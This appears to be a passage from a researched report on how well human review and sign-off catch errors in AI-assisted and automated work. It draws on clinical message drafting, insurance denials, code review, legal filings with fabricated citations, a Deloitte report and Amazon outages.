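In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues trained AI models on 144,000 of the conversations and tested drafts on about 700 others, some of them partly synthetic. Software estimated how much text a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. No physician edited the drafts, because the hospitals were not using them with patients.

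By this measure, the best models would have spared clinicians about a quarter of the work, roughly the same as starting from another clinician's reply (24%). Two competent clinicians can answer the same message very differently. For example, some like to tell patients what to do if they get worse, while others think this burdens patients more than it helps. An edit may therefore reflect a difference in taste rather than a mistake in the draft.

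Other differences were more serious. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. In a log that counts changed words, that question would count no more than a rewritten greeting.

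Better drafts may also reduce editing without reducing errors by much. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages. They expected drafts from two hospital-run models to need less editing than drafts from Epic, which supplies many US hospitals' record systems. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness.

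San Diego's system added a line by default telling the patient that the named physician had reviewed and edited the message. The line could therefore appear on a message the physician hadn't edited.

### Signing a denial in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica used internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, to show how little review a signature can involve. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. If it was not, a doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch with many others and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

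Together, those reviews took about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors over the same two months.

Cigna calls this account inaccurate and misleading. It says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks. Patients have already had the treatment when the software checks a claim, and their doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code.

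Cigna (2023) also says that the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. If the company's description is accurate, the software is not AI as most people now use the word, because comparing codes with a fixed list involves no learning. The software is still an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a set of steps that a computer follows. The distinction matters little for sign-off, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case could not check a modern AI system's recommendation either.

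Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases each had handled. The company says they have no incentive to deny claims, but the doctors could see from the scorecard that Cigna was counting their cases. It would have been more useful to reopen a random sample of the denials and count how many were wrong.

Appeals cannot replace such a sample. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials Cigna's customers appealed were overturned, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a denial from this process. If both figures applied to these claims, appeals would have reversed 4% of all denials, and nobody would have reviewed the other 95% again. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so their success rate is weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed.

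Customers sued Cigna in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. It adds that patients in such lawsuits can struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim. That difficulty is one good reason to require logs that outsiders can obtain. The court dismissed the case in August 2026, a day after the two sides filed a joint agreement, according to Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al*.

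### Code review and the faults that remain

Software teams keep more detailed records of review than most professions. In code review, an engineer reads a colleague's change and approves it or asks for corrections before it becomes part of the product. Researchers can count the faults found after release and check how the team reviewed the code that contained them.

McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects and found more faults in parts of the software where the team had reviewed a smaller share of the changes, or where reviewers had taken little part in the discussion. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes later studies with similar results, some of which also found more faults when the reviewers had little experience or did not know the project well.

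The link may be weaker than it appears. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeated the analysis on the original data and on records from the Chrome browser, and could not reproduce the effect of participation. The best predictors of new faults were earlier faults, the size of the module and the number of people who wrote it, and adding information about review barely improved the predictions.

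Review may still have helped. Engineers tend to look harder at changes that worry them, which can hide the benefit of review or even make it look harmful. In the following invented example, careful review halves the fault rate for both risky and simple changes, but the team uses it mostly on risky ones.

| Type of change | Number | Later faults | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, careful review | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
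| Risky, quick review | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Simple, careful review | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Simple, quick review | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| **All with careful review** | **2,600** | **188** | **7.2%** |
| **All with quick review** | **7,400** | **184** | **2.5%** |

In the last two rows, carefully reviewed changes have almost three times as many faults, but this may be because riskier changes get more careful review. Researchers can correct for this if they know which changes were risky, but a repository seldom records everything that worried an engineer about a change. The Dutch hospital's records probably have the opposite bias. If clinicians kept the drafts that were easy to approve, using a draft would look quicker than it is.

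### Approval from outside the team

Many companies require further approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee of people outside the team that wrote the code, before a change goes live. Regulators often want someone other than the author to approve each change, but a colleague's code review can also meet that requirement.

DORA, a long-running research programme on how companies deliver software, studied these outside approvals before AI agents wrote much code. *Streamlining change approval* reports that the approvals slowed teams down, with no evidence of fewer failed changes. DORA's 2018 book, *Accelerate*, also linked them to slower recovery when something broke.

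Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a similar finding from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's study of how financial firms manage technology changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because teams may fix or withdraw a doubtful change before the board sees it. A board that never rejects a change might still make people prepare more carefully, but then the changes it reviews should fail less often, and DORA did not find that they did.

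Selection also complicates DORA's comparison, because companies with old, fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board. If their changes fail no more often than other companies', the board may be doing some good. The comparison cannot rule this out, but it does show that companies should not assume a board makes changes safer.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board was not linked with fewer failures or better availability (the share of time a system is working). Effective change management in general was strongly linked with better availability, so the problem may be sending every change to the same board regardless of risk. Board members who have not worked on the code are unlikely to notice a fault that the team's own reviewers missed, and reviewing many harmless changes leaves them less time for the dangerous ones.

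### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

AI agents give reviewers more to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites a natural experiment in which organisations using the coding agent from the software company Cursor merged (accepted into their shared code) 26% more changes than organisations that did not use it. This figure does not show whether reviewers read the changes as carefully or whether more faults followed.

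Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, agreed on a plan with it, sometimes watched it work, though seldom for long, and reviewed the result. Some read every line if the code was going into a large existing product, but they read much less when they only wanted a prototype to show somebody.

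Several developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not thought it through by writing it themselves. One spent a long time trying to understand the code just to change something like a font size. After asking for a correction, the developers felt they had to reread everything, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change another.

They coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, or skimmed the agent's summary. Many treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. When they did not know a subject, they tended to trust the agent.

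One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". A log of this review would look exemplary because a named engineer had read and approved all the code. But the engineer admitted to being no judge of Go, so the review would probably have caught few errors specific to the language.

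Relying on tests has some merit because a good test can catch faults that a tired reader misses. But agents often write the tests as well, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both the code and the test. One developer suggested that people should take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. Reviewers would then sign off on something shorter, and they would need to know what the software should do rather than how the agent built it. This would work badly for faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a new kind of security hole.

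The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Agents now take on much larger ones, so reading every line has probably become less practical. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each shortcut is or how many faults it lets through. But the participants were experienced developers at well-resourced companies, and others seem unlikely to review more thoroughly.

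### Audit firms and banks

In June 2025, the FRC published a review of how the UK's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. The FRC found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. Audit firms document their work in great detail, so a firm can have a record of which auditor used which tool on which audit without knowing whether its audits have improved.

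Banks have used models for decades to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, so they have longer experience of checking them. Since May 2024, the Bank of England has expected banks that calculate capital with their own models to keep a list of all their models and document how they work. It also expects people who did not build a model to test it before and after the bank starts relying on it. This testing is closer to the outside tests of financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than to a signature on each decision.

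Guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011 advises banks to record when and why staff override a model, and how those decisions turn out. If the overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs changing. A bank that kept such records for an AI system would learn from the overrides instead of just counting them. The guidance describes good practice, but it is not evidence that banks that follow it make fewer mistakes.

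### Whether anyone used the logs to reduce errors

A log can deter careless review or help an organisation learn from its mistakes, but Cigna's records did neither until journalists obtained them. The best example of learning is still the personal feedback that Penda Health's managers in Nairobi gave clinicians about unresolved warnings.

Hospitals have used records of AI-drafted replies to improve the drafts, but they have mostly judged the results by what clinicians liked. In New York, the share of drafts that staff used rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, new instructions reduced thumbs-down ratings but did not change how often clinicians used the drafts. Clinicians may prefer a draft because it is more accurate, or because it is shorter and sounds more like them.

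*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 146,681 cases in which Stanford kept the patient's message, the AI's draft and the reply the clinician sent. The researchers used these records to classify errors in the drafts and build automated checks for them. The checks could show clinicians where to look, but a check that works on old messages still needs to be tested on new ones, where clinicians may ignore its warnings.

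The Dartmouth research suggests that training an AI on a log of past work is not enough. Small models trained on the 144,000 real conversations still asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts. A training method that favoured the elements a panel of doctors and nurses considered important in a reply raised the share to 29%, not far from the clinicians' 36%. Clinicians writing in a hurry may leave out questions they would have liked to ask, and a model that copies their replies will leave them out too.

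A hospital could also use records like Stanford's to measure how well its reviewers perform. Suppose it picks 500 replies at random from those that began with an AI draft, and asks independent doctors to judge both the draft and the reply the patient received. They find serious errors in 50 drafts, and the clinicians had corrected 30 of them. Of the 450 sound drafts, the clinicians had made 9 worse. The hospital would then know that its AI error rate was 10%, its detection rate 60% and its false correction rate 2%. If each case took ten minutes, the doctors would need about 83 hours in total, and the hospital could repeat the check whenever it changed the AI model.

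## Incidents in which work was approved and still wrong

When a mistake in AI-assisted work becomes public, a court or government department sometimes makes everyone involved explain what they did. Unlike a log of clicks and reading times, their answers can show who read the work, what they looked at and what they assumed. The answers may be self-serving because these people have reputations to protect, although some of the lawyers answered under oath.

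### Four names on a motion

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama punished three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow over five false citations in two motions. They were defending a former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In June 2023, the firm had warned all its lawyers that chatbots can be convincingly wrong. Its policy required them to get written permission before using one for research and to check the results fully.

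The second motion went through five steps.

1. A lawyer drafted it and sent it to the two partners who supervised him, on a Saturday in May 2025.
2. One partner sent it back at about 2:45 the next morning. He had added a citation from ChatGPT without looking it up.
3. The drafter corrected grammar and typing errors in the partner's additions. He did not check the citation, because he did not normally check citations that his supervisors added.
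4. The other partner, who led the practice group, scanned the new version and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes. He looked mainly at the facts and the headings, since his colleague had already reviewed the document.
5. The drafter signed and filed it on the Monday.

The other four false citations had reached the court in much the same way five days earlier, except that the practice group leader did not read that motion. Each motion had four lawyers' names on it, including one who had not helped prepare it. The prisoner's lawyers found the false citations.

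Work in this group normally passed from the junior lawyer up to the partners for review, so when a partner added the last piece of text, nobody thought it was their job to check it. This is an extreme version of the earlier example, in which two reviewers each check less carefully because the other is there.

The drafter told the court he knew that his signature vouched for the contents. Rule 11, the federal rule on signed filings, does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so the judge used the court's general power to discipline lawyers instead. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

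She released the firm without a penalty, partly because it had a policy, which its partner had ignored. Her decision gives other firms more reason to write a policy than to check whether anyone follows it.

### A brief that passed between two firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* was a dispute over an insurance claim. The order and sworn statements filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) show how false citations passed through two law firms.

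A partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for a trial, used three AI tools to research an outline. He emailed it to K&L Gates, which represented the same client, without mentioning AI. An associate there turned the outline into a brief. He checked the cases he had found but believed somebody had already checked the ones in the outline. A K&L Gates partner gave general comments and presumed the citations would be checked during final preparation. The Ellis George partner, who took charge of that stage, assumed they had already been checked. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

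K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they had completed the firm's training, but this did not stop them from receiving AI research by email. It might have worked better to tell the associate, in a one-line note before the brief reached the court, that the outline came partly from AI, because he was evidently willing to check cases when he thought it was his job.

The retired judge handling the dispute could not find two of the authorities and asked the lawyers about them that afternoon. About two hours later they sent a corrected brief, which still contained around half a dozen AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident the problem was limited to the two citations the judge had questioned. The lawyers checked every citation only after the judge ordered them to explain themselves under oath.

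The judge had found the brief persuasive, and discovered the fakes when he looked up the cases to read more. He wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a court order. He threw out the briefs, refused the client's request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, but did not punish the individual lawyers. The Alabama court punished the individual lawyers but not their firm. Fining the firm seems more likely to change how its lawyers pass work to each other, while punishing the signer gives each lawyer a stronger personal reason to look up the cases.

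### Court orders that skipped review

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 and later explained why in letters prompted by a Senate inquiry. Neals (2025) reports that an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a securities case, against the judge's spoken instructions and the law school's policy. Wingate (2025) reports that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order.

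Both judges normally put a draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results their clerks verify. In both cases, somebody published an early draft before that review. Neither letter explains how this happened.

Grassley (2025), the senator who demanded the explanations, listed the errors that defence lawyers had reported in the New Jersey opinion, including quotations that the defendants denied making and wrong accounts of how earlier cases ended. MeriTalk reports that the Mississippi order named people who were not parties to the case and cited declarations by four people who had no connection to it. The lawyers in the cases again noticed the errors, when the New Jersey opinion had been public for about three weeks and the Mississippi order for no more than three days.

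The drafts never reached the reviewers, so more careful reviewers would not have helped. The court needed a way to stop unreviewed drafts from being published. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. A missing printout is easy to notice, unlike a missing check. Neals also tightened his review process and put his ban on AI in writing. The ban may not achieve much, since the partner at Butler Snow broke a written rule.

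### A consulting report with invented sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its welfare penalties. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge. BABL AI's *Deloitte to Refund Part of $290,000 Government Contract After AI Errors* credits Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, with discovering the errors and alerting the media.

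In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case, which must have seemed like minor editing. Everyone on the team had received training that included checking AI output against source materials. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

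The errors therefore entered the report after most of the work was finished, as they did in the Butler Snow motions. A reviewer who has approved the analysis may see little reason to reread the footnotes after a change that was supposed to affect only their formatting. The European Commission's labelling guidelines are meant to guard against such late changes by AI.

In letters to Deloitte, Rishniw (2025, *Urgent response requested*), a senior official at the department, wrote that the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She also disputed its claim that it had told the department what caused the errors. At her request, Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The repayment was A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

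Deloitte's September letter describes staff reviewing the AI output, but in October its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if staff looked over the citations but skipped a more thorough check that the firm required. Neither letter identifies the missing step, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers opened any of the sources.

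In September, before the apology, Deloitte reviewed the whole report again under its chief risk officer and concluded that the errors did not affect its findings. A critic in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and non-expert method. Invented references prevent readers from checking a recommendation, though they do not prove it wrong. The second review may not have caught everything either. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), another corrected version replaced the September one in February 2026.

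### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours after what the company called an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff about a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon already had ordinary code review, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out, so the new part would have been a separate approval for AI-assisted work. The Financial Times also reported that a briefing note had linked a run of incidents to AI-assisted changes, among other causes.

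Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that it had no such sign-off requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

Later reports did not settle the dispute. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Fortune also quotes a blog post in which Amazon said that, in the one AI-related incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Yet on its website Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user's error spread too far.

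Both explanations could be true, because the advice could have led to the mistake and weak safeguards could have made it serious. But a rule requiring approval of AI-written code would not have applied, since the AI wrote none. A reviewer would have had to ask where the engineer got the idea and notice that the wiki was out of date.

Whatever the truth about the sign-off rule, Amazon did tighten its reviews. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This seems to have been a form of selective review, based on how important the system was rather than whether anyone had used AI. The 90 days ended months ago, but Amazon does not seem to have published any results.

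Amazon had a similar dispute over a December 2025 incident involving Kiro, its AI coding tool. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval normally required. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, and afterwards made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. The two accounts differ on the AI's role, but in both, an engineer could do more than the normal controls allow.

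### How the approvals failed

| What went wrong | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody made the check | The two judges' withdrawn orders; Amazon's December incident, as the Financial Times describes it |
| Each person assumed that someone else had checked | *Johnson v. Dunn*; *Lacey v. State Farm* |
| The checker lacked time or good sources | Possibly the rushed correction in *Lacey*; the outdated wiki at Amazon |
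| Someone ignored a rule | The partner at Butler Snow; the intern in New Jersey; Deloitte's policy on telling clients |
| Someone checked but missed errors | Deloitte's citations |

Most of these incidents happened only because more than one thing went wrong. The partner's breach of policy at Butler Snow would have done no harm if the signer had looked up five cases. A check on the finished document can catch an error even when someone has broken the rules about who may use AI. Butler Snow has since promised such a check. Its lawyers must confirm before filing that every citation, whatever its source, exists, is accurate and is relevant.

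Lack of time explains little in the two law firm cases. The lawyers had access to legal databases, and the Alabama judge found that even a cursory spot check would have revealed the problem. In *Lacey*, five days passed between the outline and the filing. The lawyers were busy, but they had time to look up 27 citations if any of them had thought it was their job.

### What incidents leave out

Errors caught in review don't become incidents, so these cases cannot show how often sign-off works. Suppose one law firm produces 10,000 AI-assisted briefs, of which 200 contain a fake citation, and its reviewers catch 190 of them. Another firm produces 500 briefs, of which 10 contain a fake citation, and reviews none of them. Both firms have ten public incidents, even though the first caught 95% of its faulty briefs.

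For the same reason, it is not surprising that an outsider found the error in all the legal cases and at Deloitte, because there would have been no scandal to investigate if a colleague had found it first.

Public incidents also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can confirm that a case does not exist, so when a citation to a nonexistent case gets through, the usual explanation is that nobody checked. Court orders seldom involve reviewers who looked carefully and still missed a harder error, like the physicians who read drafts about a blood clot and sent them anyway. A regulator who studied only incidents would probably conclude that the main problem is getting people to check, but the experiments show that checking often fails too.

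There is no complete list of incidents to sample from. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) wrote that it knew of cases in which judges had taken action over the use of AI in court filings, but that it did not systematically track them nationally.

*Johnson v. Dunn* is unusual because someone also counted the work that had gone right. Butler Snow paid another firm to examine more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the lawyers involved, going back to April 2023. The 28 lawyers who did this found no other invented cases, so the five known fakes were about one citation in 500. This reassured the judge, who decided not to suspend the three lawyers from practising in her district. But it is weak evidence that the group's reviews worked, because by the lawyers' own sworn accounts, none of the other citations came from a public chatbot. Chatbot citations are known to have reached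 the signer only twice, and he caught none of them.

### Whether records helped

Records helped investigators work out who had done what, but no log revealed the original error in any of the legal cases or at Deloitte. The most useful records were ordinary emails and saved drafts. In Alabama, email timestamps showed how quickly the practice group leader had approved the second motion. In *Lacey*, the judge traced the false citations from one firm to the other by comparing three versions of the brief with the saved outline.

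The emails were less informative about the AI. The Ellis George partner could not tell whether one of his three tools had invented the citations or he had made mistakes copying them. A log of the tools' answers would have settled this, and might have shown the firm which tool to stop using.

Outsiders also need to be able to see the records. Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view, saying people might otherwise cite them, although the courts kept copies. Wingate's order is still available only because someone attached it to a later motion. He called the mistakes "clerical" in an August order and disclosed the use of AI in an October letter, after the Senate inquiry. In Australia, freedom of information requests led to the release of the letters between Deloitte and the government.

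Amazon, like most software companies, presumably has much better records than any of these organisations. It told reporters it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. But according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, it has not released data that would let anyone else analyse the causes. To test the claim, outsiders would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, who approved them, and how many of each kind caused an incident.
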